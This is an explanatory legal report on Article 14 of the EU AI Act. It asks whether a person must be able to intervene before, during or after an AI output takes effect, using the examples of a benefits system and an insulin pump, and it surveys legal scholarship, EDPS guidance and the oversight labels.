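# When a Human Must Be Able to Intervene: Oversight Before, During and After an AI Decision under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

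## At what points can a person oversee an AI system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its rules apply only from later dates. Its most detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives a public benefit. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use.

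Article 14 does not state outright when, in the course of a decision, a person must be able to act. On one view, oversight is effective only if someone can step in before harm occurs, while on another, it can be enough for someone to find and correct the mistake afterwards. No court has ruled on the point, because Article 14 does not apply yet.

### Two examples

The points at which a person can oversee an AI system depend largely on the kind of decision. Spain's AI supervisory agency uses two invented cases in its non-binding guide to human oversight, which is meant to help companies prepare for the Act (AESIA, 2025). One is a system that grants social aid automatically. The other is a "smart" insulin pump that calculates doses from blood measurements for people with a chronic disease.

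A wrong refusal of aid usually does its damage over days or weeks, so an official who notices the mistake early can still reverse it and pay what is owed. A wrong dose of insulin can't be removed once it enters the body, and it begins to act soon afterwards.

AESIA considers what would happen if a physical fault in the device distorted the blood readings, the system proposed an unsuitable dose, and the patient injected it without a doctor checking it. It concludes that medical control would have passed entirely to a system that makes errors. The patient stands between the proposal and the injection, but has no independent reading to compare with the faulty one and so no particular reason to refuse. A person can therefore be at the right point in the process to intervene and still provide no oversight. If a pump delivered the dose automatically, there would be no person between the proposal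 and the injection.

### The life of one decision

An AI decision is a series of events, and two of them need separate names. The output is the prediction, score, recommendation, decision or action that the system produces. The output takes effect when it changes something for a person or in the world, which may be much later. For each example, the table follows one decision from the design of the system to the correction of a mistake, with details filled in for illustration.

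| Stage | Aid system | Insulin pump | Oversight possible at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A software company builds the model that assesses applications | A manufacturer builds the model that calculates doses | Anticipatory oversight |
| Settings | The benefits office decides which scores go to a caseworker | A doctor sets a maximum dose | Anticipatory oversight |
| Approval for use | The head of the office allows the system to handle real applications | The doctor prescribes the pump for this patient | Anticipatory oversight |
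| Output | The system rates an applicant as ineligible | The system calculates a dose that is too high | Prior approval; real-time oversight |
| Effect | The refusal goes out and no payment starts | The pump delivers the insulin | Real-time oversight, if someone can still halt the process |
| Harm | The applicant cannot pay the rent | The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low | Real-time oversight can limit further harm |
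| Discovery | An audit or a complaint brings the error to light | An alarm or the patient's symptoms reveal it | Ex post review; redress |
| Correction | The office grants the aid and pays the arrears | The patient takes sugar and the doctor changes the settings | Ex post review; redress |

Anticipatory oversight consists of the choices that people make before the system runs, such as limits, thresholds and the approval of its deployment. They can revise these choices during the system's life. Prior approval is a rule that an individual output cannot take effect until a person has confirmed it. Real-time oversight means watching a system that acts by itself, with the power to change, block or stop what it does as it runs. Ex post review is examination and correction by the organisation after an output has taken effect. Redress covers correction or compensation that the affected person has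 to ask for, through an explanation, a complaint, an appeal or a court. (Writers on oversight also describe people as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", which are labels for a person's role and do not by themselves fix a moment on this timeline.)

The table puts harm before discovery, which is often the order, but an error can also be discovered before it does serious harm. Suppose the benefits office sends a refusal on Monday, spots the error on Tuesday and withdraws the letter on Wednesday, before the applicant has missed any payment. The correction came ex post, because the output had already taken effect, but it came before any serious harm. Much of the disagreement about later correction concerns this time between effect and harm. It may last weeks for aid, but it may be short for insulin, where correction depends on somebody noticing the low blood sugar in time to treat it.

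The interval between output and effect also varies, and the organisation has some choice over its length. A benefits office can hold back a refusal for a day while a caseworker reads the file, with little inconvenience to anyone. Such a delay is not always practical, even where it seems the safest option. If a pump waited for a doctor to confirm each dose, it would lose most of the advantage of calculating doses automatically, and a late dose can itself do harm.

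Nobody can schedule the discovery stage, when an error in a decision is found. An applicant who receives an unexplained refusal has a reason to complain, but the office will find an overpayment only if it checks for one, because the applicant has no reason to complain about it. The office may then ask for the money back long after the applicant has spent it.

### Two meanings of "ex ante"

Lawyers often call oversight that comes before an event "ex ante". In discussions of AI, the phrase can mean either that people made choices before anyone used the system or that a person looked at a particular output before it took effect. The difference matters a great deal to the person affected by the output.

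Suppose the managers of a benefits office test an aid system in January, set a cautious threshold and approve it for use. In June the system refuses an applicant and sends the letter automatically. The managers can truthfully say that they exercised ex ante oversight, in the sense of anticipatory oversight. But the applicant can also rightly object that there was no prior approval, since no human considered the case before the refusal.

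The two also catch different mistakes. A cap on any single insulin dose, which a doctor sets in advance, works even when no doctor is awake. But it doesn't stop a dose that is below the cap and still wrong for the patient that night. Prior approval could catch that dose if the person reviewing it has the time and information to see the problem. Anyone who argues that Article 14 demands "ex ante oversight" therefore has to specify which of the two it demands.

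### What the AI Act covers

The Act regulates AI according to four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. The third level covers systems with limited risk, and the fourth covers the many remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through its use, if Annex III lists that use as sensitive. The annex covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential public services, so it includes the aid system. The second is by being a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires an assessment by an outside body. An insulin pump would normally be high-risk in this second way, since Annex I includes the law on medical devices.

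A high-risk AI system remains high-risk when a person is added to the process, because human involvement cannot alter the system's intended purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines from the Commission. On this reading, a benefits office could not avoid Article 14 by having a clerk sign every refusal, because the clerk is part of how the office complies with the Act.

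The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the aid example, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the benefits office. This division affects the timing of oversight because the provider makes its choices long before any individual decision and is rarely present when the system produces an output.

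The current text of Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks. How much oversight is required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article adds a form of prior approval by two people, with exceptions. AESIA interprets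 the general requirement as human presence "at some point in the process", without specifying which point.

### When Article 14 begins to apply

Article 14 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reasons were delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

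Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of this amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette (available through EUR-Lex), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The Official Journal is the authoritative record, so the May date is best treated as a mistake.

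Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo's complaint is that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, which is a separate dispute, but this assessment seems about right for Article 14. Organisations have sixteen more months to comply for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems, but the question of when a person must be able to intervene remains unanswered.

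The high-risk requirements generally apply to systems already on the market before the relevant new date only if their design changes significantly after it. Public authorities have a separate deadline. If a benefits office was already running its aid system before 2 December 2027, the office and the system's provider must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they change nothing.

The pump could stay outside the AI Act's new requirements for longer. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) in the text on EUR-Lex, the exemption covers a type and model, not an individual device. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before 2 August 2028 may therefore keep selling that model without meeting those requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Medical device law still applies. Awkwardly, Article 14 might apply to the pump last, although late intervention helps less there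 than in the other examples.

It is also uncertain whether Article 14 will apply in full to some products. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned. Medical devices could be among the products affected.

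### Standards and guidelines

Laws like the AI Act leave much of the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

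One standard is now finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers the provider's quality management under Article 17, so following it does not create a presumption that a system meets the human oversight requirements.

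The standard meant for Article 14 is still a draft, and its number has changed, which can cause confusion. At the end of 2025, AESIA still described prEN 18229-1 as a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The drafters have since split it. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, all under development in July 2026.

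Part 3 deals directly with timing. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute DIN's edition of the draft, lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and on cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The drafters evidently regard later review as a kind of human oversight. This gives the more permissive view of Article 14 some support, but not much, since a measure can count as oversight without being sufficient by itself for a given risk. The draft may also change, as DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

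The Commission's guidance has so far concentrated on the prior question of which systems are high-risk. It published draft guidelines on this on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Guidance on the requirements, including Article 14, was to follow separately and will also be non-binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

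## Does Article 14 require that a person can act before harm occurs?

Until the Court of Justice rules on Article 14, readers have to work out from the law itself when a person must be able to intervene. EU courts interpret a provision by looking at its wording, purpose and context, and sometimes its drafting history. For Article 14, these do not all support the same answer.

Article 14 mainly regulates design. The provider has to build the system so that people can do certain things, but (apart from a special rule on remote biometric identification) the article does not oblige anyone to do them in a given case. The dispute is therefore over whether the person overseeing the system must be able to act before harm occurs, or whether being able to put things right afterwards can be enough. Requiring that a person be able to act beforehand is still less demanding than requiring prior approval.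 A caseworker who can block any refusal of aid before it goes out has that ability even if she is allowed to let refusals go out unread.

### The wording of the article

The wording that sounds most like a rule about time is in paragraph 1, which requires that people be able to oversee AI systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This period covers the whole time a system is in use, not a single decision, and a benefits office may use its aid system for years. An official who withdraws Monday's refusal on Wednesday, as in the earlier example, acts while the system is in use but after the output has taken effect, so the phrase does not settle whether the official acted soon enough. It does prohibit a provider from testing a system thoroughly, selling it and leaving nobody able to supervise it.

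Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, read the phrase a little differently. They wrote in April 2024 about the provisional agreement between the EU institutions, which is very close to the final text. In their view, the period seems to begin with use, but the provider has to consider most of the measures at the design stage because they are technical or organisational. The period ends when someone presses the stop button, because there is then nothing left to supervise, and any later study of the system's records is error analysis rather than oversight. Their view doesn't exclude the official who withdraws a refusal on Wednesday, because the aid system is still running.

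Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A person can prevent harm only before it occurs. Minimising a risk is broader, because Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An official who restores a wrongly refused payment within two days reduces the risk in this sense by making such errors less serious, though not less likely. How much this helps depends on how much of the harm occurs before the correction.

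Paragraph 4(d) comes closest to a timeline. In the text on the European Commission's website, the person must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or otherwise to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Each option fits a different moment:

- Deciding not to use the system comes before there is any output.
- An official who disregards an output leaves it out of account when making the decision, so the output cannot yet have taken effect.
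- Overriding an output means putting another decision in its place, either just before it takes effect or as it does so.
- Reversing fits best with an output that has already taken effect, such as a refusal that the office then withdraws.

"Reverse" is the best textual evidence that the lawmakers accepted later correction, but it is weaker than it looks, because a supervisor can also reverse an output before it takes effect, such as the system's rating of an applicant an hour before the letter goes out. The "or" in the list may also mean that the overseer must have every power on it, including those that are useful only beforehand, just as a hotel that promises guests they may pay by card or in cash must accept both. On that reading, a system that offered only reversal would not meet the requirement.

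The opening words of paragraph 4 soften this argument. The system must enable people to do everything on the list only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can leave out a power that would be pointless or excessive for that system. Leaving out the power to disregard a refusal would be harder to justify if the letter sits in a queue overnight anyway and blocking it would add almost no burden.

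Paragraph 4(e) adds the power to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state, meaning one in which it causes no further danger. This is the plainest form of real-time oversight. It can only limit harm that has not yet happened, and it is subject to the same qualification as the other powers.

Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which appears to allow the moment of intervention to differ between systems. Griesel and Matschak point out that the law does not explain terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "context". But they also stress that Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act already classes as high-risk, so proportionate oversight should generally be demanding, and more so as systems become more automated.

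### Recital 73

Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. *Recital 73*, which deals with human oversight, contains the strongest language about acting in advance. Under it, high-risk systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene in order to avoid negative consequences or risks". An overseer can only avoid a consequence by intervening before it occurs.

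This is less decisive than it first appears, because the official who withdraws the refusal on Wednesday also avoids the negative consequence, a missed payment. The words "if" and "when" also let the overseer choose the moment, which makes sense only if there is more than one. But guiding someone's decision about when to intervene would be odd if the only opportunity came after the damage.

The recital's first sentence suggests that human intervention can come after harm occurs. Under that sentence, people should be able to ensure that the impacts of high-risk systems "are addressed over the system's lifecycle", and an impact has usually already happened when someone addresses it.

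Both passages seem to be later additions. *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), a French web page, reproduces a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal. The draft's recital on oversight already calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override and for competent overseers with the authority to do their job, but it lacks both the phrase about deciding when to intervene and the one about impacts over the lifecycle. The lawmakers therefore strengthened the case for both early intervention and later correction in the same recital, which makes it hard to quote either passage as their settled view.

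### The list in the 2020 White Paper

The European Commission had been much more explicit about timing in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document published fourteen months before the proposal for the AI Act. The White Paper listed forms that human oversight could take, and the Commission described the list as non-exhaustive. The table sets each form beside its closest counterpart in the final Act.

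| Form of oversight in the White Paper | The Commission's example | Closest counterpart in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect | Only a person may reject an application for social security benefits | Article 14(5), for remote biometric identification |
| The output takes effect at once, and a person can intervene afterwards | An AI system rejects a credit card application, and a person can review the rejection | The power to "reverse" an output in Article 14(4)(d) |
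| A person monitors the running system and can intervene or switch it off | A driverless car has a stop button | Article 14(4)(a) and (e) |
| Designers limit what the system can do | A driverless car stops operating when visibility is poor | Article 14(3)(a) and the built-in limits in recital 73 |

The Commission was writing only about applications it considered high-risk, so it did not reserve later review for trivial cases. Its credit card example is especially relevant because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are now on the Act's high-risk list. Griesel and Matschak count both later review and prior validation among the measures with a high intensity of intervention.

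But under the Commission's list, later review is not always enough. The Commission placed the refusal of social security benefits in the opposite category, where only a person may decide. An aid system that sends out refusals automatically would have failed that standard, however quickly an official corrected the mistakes.

Article 14 contains no such list. Its absence is unlikely to mean that Parliament and the Council, which adopt EU laws together, rejected the idea of output that takes effect at once with human review afterwards. The list is already missing from the recital in the leaked draft, and Griesel and Matschak find that neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's amendments took up ideas of this kind from the White Paper. So the list seems to have dropped out inside the Commission, before Parliament and the Council had a text to negotiate. The list also included prior validation,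 so if its omission shows that the lawmakers rejected later review, it equally shows that they rejected prior validation as a general form of oversight.

A better argument for reading something into the change is that built-in limits and monitoring with a stop function, which both work before or during the effect, have clear counterparts in the final Act. Later review survives, at most, in the word "reverse". A court could reasonably give this some weight. But the Commission's White Paper described arrangements, such as output that waits for validation, whereas in Article 14 the lawmakers described what an overseer must be able to do. Most of the old arrangements can be built from those abilities, so the lawmakers most likely left the choice of arrangement open. Griesel and Matschak regard this as a missed chance to set rules on how often and how closely people must be involved in particular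 sectors.

In a policy paper from 2021, the year it proposed the Act, the Commission said that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum, according to Griesel and Matschak. It also wanted doctors to make the final decision on treating a patient. Article 14, however, contains no such general rule for these fields. Where the final Act requires two people to confirm an identification, it allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

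The negotiations after 2021 mostly changed how demanding oversight should be. Griesel and Matschak trace several of the amendments:

- The Commission wanted overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations fully. Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones.
- Parliament wrote proportionality into the first paragraph. The negotiators moved much of this to paragraph 3, where the measures must be commensurate with the risks.
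- The final text requires the stop function to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which is more precise than a demand simply to interrupt it.

A failed amendment bears more directly on timing. Parliament wanted an exception to the stop requirement where human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance, but the negotiators left it out. Griesel and Matschak find this hard to understand, since switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could be fatal. The omission suggests that the lawmakers valued the power to step in while a system is running and did not want providers to escape the requirement too easily. But the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow much the same exception, so the omission is only modest evidence of this.

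### The case for requiring intervention before the effect

The two general readings of Article 14 differ only over outputs that take effect by themselves. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article about courts that use AI to support decisions, considers judges who review each output and choose whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. Such an output has no effect until the judge acts, so the judge has the opportunity to intervene beforehand whatever Article 14 requires about timing, but may not use that opportunity well.

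When an output takes effect automatically, the stricter view is that the provider complies only if a person can block or change the output beforehand. This report calls this the before-effect reading. Under it, someone must be able to stop each output, but no one has to review every one.

The argument starts from the words "effectively" and "prevent". If the overseer learns of a wrong output only after the damage is done, it is hard to call that effective oversight of the output, whatever good the overseer does later. The powers in paragraph 4(d) apply "in any particular situation", which suggests that the overseer must be able to act on individual outputs. The Act also deals separately with what happens after harm in Chapter IX, which covers the monitoring of systems on the market, the reporting of serious incidents, and remedies. If correction after harm were enough for Article 14 as well,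 the article would seem to add rather little.

The strongest argument for this reading comes from fundamental rights. Suppose the aid system refuses an applicant because of her ethnic origin, and the benefits office withdraws the refusal two days later, before she has missed any payment. She has lost no money, but the office has still discriminated against her, and that wrong was complete when the refusal took effect. With this kind of harm, there may be no useful time to intervene between the effect and the harm. Article 14 expressly protects fundamental rights, so considering only financial loss and physical injury leaves out part of its purpose.

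Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This rule is good evidence that Article 14 imposes no general duty of prior approval. But being able to block an output is different from having to confirm it, so the rule does not support the common objection that people overseeing other systems need not be able to act in advance.

A more serious difficulty is that some systems act too quickly or too continuously for a person to block each output. Nobody can stop a dose from an automatic insulin pump before delivery, so on a strict before-effect reading no provider could lawfully sell the pump. Yet the Act places systems like this in the category it allows under conditions, not among the practices it bans. Paragraph 4(b) is also evidence against the strict reading, because it warns of automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform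 or recommend, which implies that some high-risk systems do more than that. Lawmakers probably would not have banned a whole class of automatic devices through an article on oversight without saying so.

A defender of the reading could reply that the doctor has already acted before the effect by setting a maximum dose. That would let the pump comply. But if a limit set months ago counts as acting on tonight's dose, the reading no longer serves its purpose, which was to require that a person be able to intervene on each individual output.

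The argument from Chapter IX is also weaker than it sounds. The chapter mainly covers how providers and authorities deal with problems in a system and what remedies affected people have, whereas Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it operates. A caseworker's power to withdraw a wrong refusal would matter even if Chapter IX applied in full.

### The case for judging the measures together

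Under the alternative, combined-measures reading, Article 14 requires all the oversight measures together to reduce the risks as far as the system and its use demand, but does not set when a person must be able to intervene for every output. A person's power to reverse an output after it has taken effect can be one of these measures, and for some outputs it may provide most of the risk reduction.

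Paragraph 3 fits this reading well. It refers to "measures" in the plural, allows the provider to build them in or leave them to the deployer, and ties them to the risks. Paragraph 2 adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which makes it a backstop within a larger set of safeguards. The Commission's expert group on AI had already treated it that way in its 2019 ethics guidelines. According to Griesel and Matschak, the group always understood oversight as one component among several, so more intensive testing might make up for less supervision.

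The stated purpose of oversight has also changed in a way that supports this reading. In the European Commission's White Paper, human oversight was meant to keep AI from undermining human autonomy or causing other adverse effects. Article 14(2) mentions only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the aim were to keep decisions under human control, a person would presumably have to take part in each one before it had any effect. If the aim is to reduce risk, the timing of a person's intervention matters because harm can occur before it. The contrast is not perfect, since some fundamental rights also protect autonomy.

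A provider could stretch the combined-measures reading to cover almost anything. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm publication In Principle, describes a form of oversight in which people control only how a system operates in the aggregate. In its example, an AI system decides on employees' salary increases, and the overseers check only that the results keep to a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions. This check may reveal that women receive smaller increases than men, but it would not help an employee whose file contains somebody else's performance record. A company that relied on it alone would struggle to show that anyone can disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation".

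The reading therefore needs a lower limit, which the words "effectively" and "prevent or minimise" supply. Being able to correct an output does not reduce the risk of harm that occurs before anyone can correct it, so an earlier measure has to reduce that risk. Quick reversal may remove most of the financial danger from the aid system, though not the discrimination, but it removes almost none of the danger from the insulin pump.

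With this limit, the combined-measures reading fits the text better than the before-effect reading. It gives effect to the words "reverse" and "commensurate" without implicitly banning automatic devices. Article 14 would still require effective protection before harm whenever correction would come too late, though not always a person who can block each output. A court could disagree, particularly if it thought that no later correction can remedy a violation of fundamental rights. The reading also leaves open what kind of earlier protection is sufficient, including whether a limit set in advance can be enough when nobody is watching.

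### What legal scholars have concluded

Griesel and Matschak conclude that it "does not seem to be necessary" for a person to validate an output before it takes effect. They leave open whether real-time oversight is always required or depends on the individual system. Their conclusion rules out a general duty of prior approval, but it does not commit them to a view on whether a person must be able to act before harm occurs, because a person could have the power to block outputs in advance without having to approve each one.

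Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined when oversight must happen under the Commission's original proposal, what must be overseen, and who must do it. She found ambiguities and gaps, and warned against relying too much on providers to secure the infrastructure for oversight. This warning matters for timing because the provider decides, before the sale, whether an aid system can hold a refusal in a queue. If the software sends each letter immediately, the benefits office may only be able to correct refusals afterwards.

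Research on what makes oversight work also bears on when it should happen, even where it does not interpret Article 14 as a rule about timing. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that people are supposed to make AI systems safer and more accurate but are not reliable overseers, since they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Griesel and Matschak report that Laux also distinguishes oversight in which the decision depends on a person's judgement from oversight through subsequent reviews and audits. Laux therefore counts later review as a form of oversight, but this leaves open whether it is enough for a particular high-risk system. The evidence that overseers are unreliable weakens any reading of Article 14 that relies entirely on one person at one moment, whether before or after the decision takes effect.

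Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, wrote a chapter on Article 14 for a commentary published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and the environment in which they work. None of these specifies when the overseer must act, but each can fail because of timing, for example when an official has full authority over a refusal but only thirty seconds to exercise it. Fink also holds that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, and are better at giving those affected a hearing. If she is right, a power to block any refusal before it takes effect could catch few mistakes, even if it looks impressive in the technical documentation.

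*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four general conditions for effective oversight, which the European Data Protection Supervisor has since adopted in its own work. The overseer needs a means of intervening and overriding the system's decisions, access to the relevant information, the agency to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A caseworker who reviews a refusal two days late can meet all four, because the refusal can still be changed. A doctor who reads the pump's records in the morning may meet the last three, but has no means of overriding a dose that the patient received at midnight. Applied in this way, the conditions support the lower limit on the combined-measures reading, because later action can be effective only while there is still something to change.

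### The Data Protection Supervisor's two definitions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has published two documents on human oversight. A reader looking for an official answer could easily think they conflict.

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on automated decision-making, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS accepts that oversight can occur at different stages, but considers real-time oversight the most consequential because a person can still step in before the system's "output takes effect". "Real-time" here covers any supervision of a live system, including a check on an output that has not yet taken effect.

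This seems to support the before-effect reading, and the paper makes similar points elsewhere. The EDPS warns that sampling, in which people review only a selection of a system's decisions, is retrospective, so harmful outcomes may already have occurred by the time anyone finds them, if anyone does. In a footnote it quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who considers it insufficient to rely only on remedies after the event when algorithms can do damage on a vast scale, some of it possibly irreversible. In addition to such remedies, she asks for earlier protection, for instance requirements that an authority must fulfil before it may use a system at all. This kind of anticipatory oversight need not involve a person who can block each output.

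The paper also describes the limits of intervention in real time. If the police arrest and search people whom a system has picked out, then release them after a human assessment, the assessment prevents further harm but not the arrest.

The paper is about how well different arrangements work, and the EDPS states that it offers no legal interpretation. One can believe that early intervention usually works best and still think that Article 14 allows later correction in some cases.

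In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist defines human oversight as measures aimed at minimising negative effects on individuals "during and after the operation" of the system. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. It may describe when people act, which would seem to be a retreat from the emphasis on real time, or it may describe when the negative effects occur. On the second reading, the measures could all be taken before the system operates.

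The checklist's contents partly resolve the doubt. Some items concern action while a system is running, such as override buttons that operators can reach easily and the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisals. Others concern action after the event, such as audits of decision logs and accessible appeals for those affected. The EDPS clearly regards both as part of good oversight. This is consistent with the 2025 paper, which is the checklist's starting point and also recommended regular audits. That paper concentrated on real-time oversight, while the checklist is meant to cover everything an institution should have in place.

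The EDPS adds that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance and is not meant to determine where the law requires human oversight. The checklist's words "during and after" therefore do not prove that later review satisfies Article 14.

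## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" mean, and which fits Article 14?

Lawyers and engineers often classify human oversight by whether a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". The text of Article 14 on the European Commission's website uses none of these terms, but people who explain the article use them often, and in conflicting ways. Spain's AESIA usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk systems, while Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that human oversight in the legal sense always happens on the loop. These positions differ less than they seem to, because AESIA means something different by "on the loop".

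### Where the labels come from

The labels spread largely through the debate on autonomous weapons. In military planning, the loop is usually the cycle of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. The *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 US plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor how machines carried out certain decisions. It also predicted that machines would complete the whole cycle in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047, yet it called for the people monitoring them to keep the ability to override a system instantaneously. At that speed, an override might call off the rest of a mission, but it could hardly stop a particular reaction.

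Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used the labels to sort weapons into three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input. The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons instead used "semi-autonomous" for the lowest level it covered, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

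These categories leave out how much time the person has. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator was formally on the loop but could barely supervise it. It also described an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, operators have half a second to override it, and few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. A person in the loop may also have too little time. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome had to give the command to fire, but had to decide almost at once for the interception to work.

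### The EU expert group's definitions

The European Commission's expert group on AI brought the vocabulary into its 2019 ethics guidelines. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web guide to trustworthy AI, repeats the group's definitions, which concern what a person is able to do:

- **In the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **On the loop:** a person can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation.
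- **In command:** a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

Writing about AI in general, the group added that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A bank that screens millions of card payments for fraud could not have an employee look at each one, and its customers would not want to wait at the till for the check. The remark does not show that human approval is impractical for high-risk systems in particular. A benefits office that issues forty refusals a day could probably have an employee review each one.

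The expert group's definitions differ from the military ones in a way that affects the timing of oversight. The group counts a person as in the loop if she *can* intervene in every decision. A caseworker who can block any refusal of aid would qualify, even if the system doesn't need her approval. Under Human Rights Watch's definitions she would be on the loop, because the system goes ahead without her command. The group's definition of "on the loop" also covers people who shape the system while designing it, whom the military categories don't cover.

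The definition of "in command" influenced Article 14 most clearly. The expert group said that command can include deciding not to use a system in a particular situation, or being able to override its decisions. Paragraph 4(d) gives the overseer very similar powers, in similar words. The ability to monitor the system's operation, in paragraph 4(a), is close to the group's idea of being on the loop, and the rule that two people confirm a remote biometric identification puts both of them in the loop. Article 14 uses none of the three labels but includes parts of all three ideas, so the lawmakers probably did not mean to prescribe a single model.

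AESIA's guide opens with much the same definitions, but later replaces two of them. In the later definitions, a person in the loop intervenes in every action ("ex ante" oversight), while a person on the loop intervenes only afterwards ("ex post"). AESIA advises against relying on ex post oversight for high-risk systems because some effects on fundamental rights are hard to reverse. It wants an official to validate each award of aid, and a doctor to validate or adjust each dose before the patient loads it into the insulin pump. Neither of the later definitions covers an official who can stop a refusal before it goes out but doesn't have to approve it.

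### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux's account does include that official. They set aside the image of a loop, which they think hides more than it reveals, and ask what has to happen for a process to produce a decision. (Computer scientists also use "human in the loop" for someone who labels training examples for a learning system, which has little to do with overseeing decisions.) They start from the default path, the course the process follows if nobody outside it intervenes.

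A person is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without her contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision without her by default, but she can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch, which can redirect the process but is not needed for it to run.

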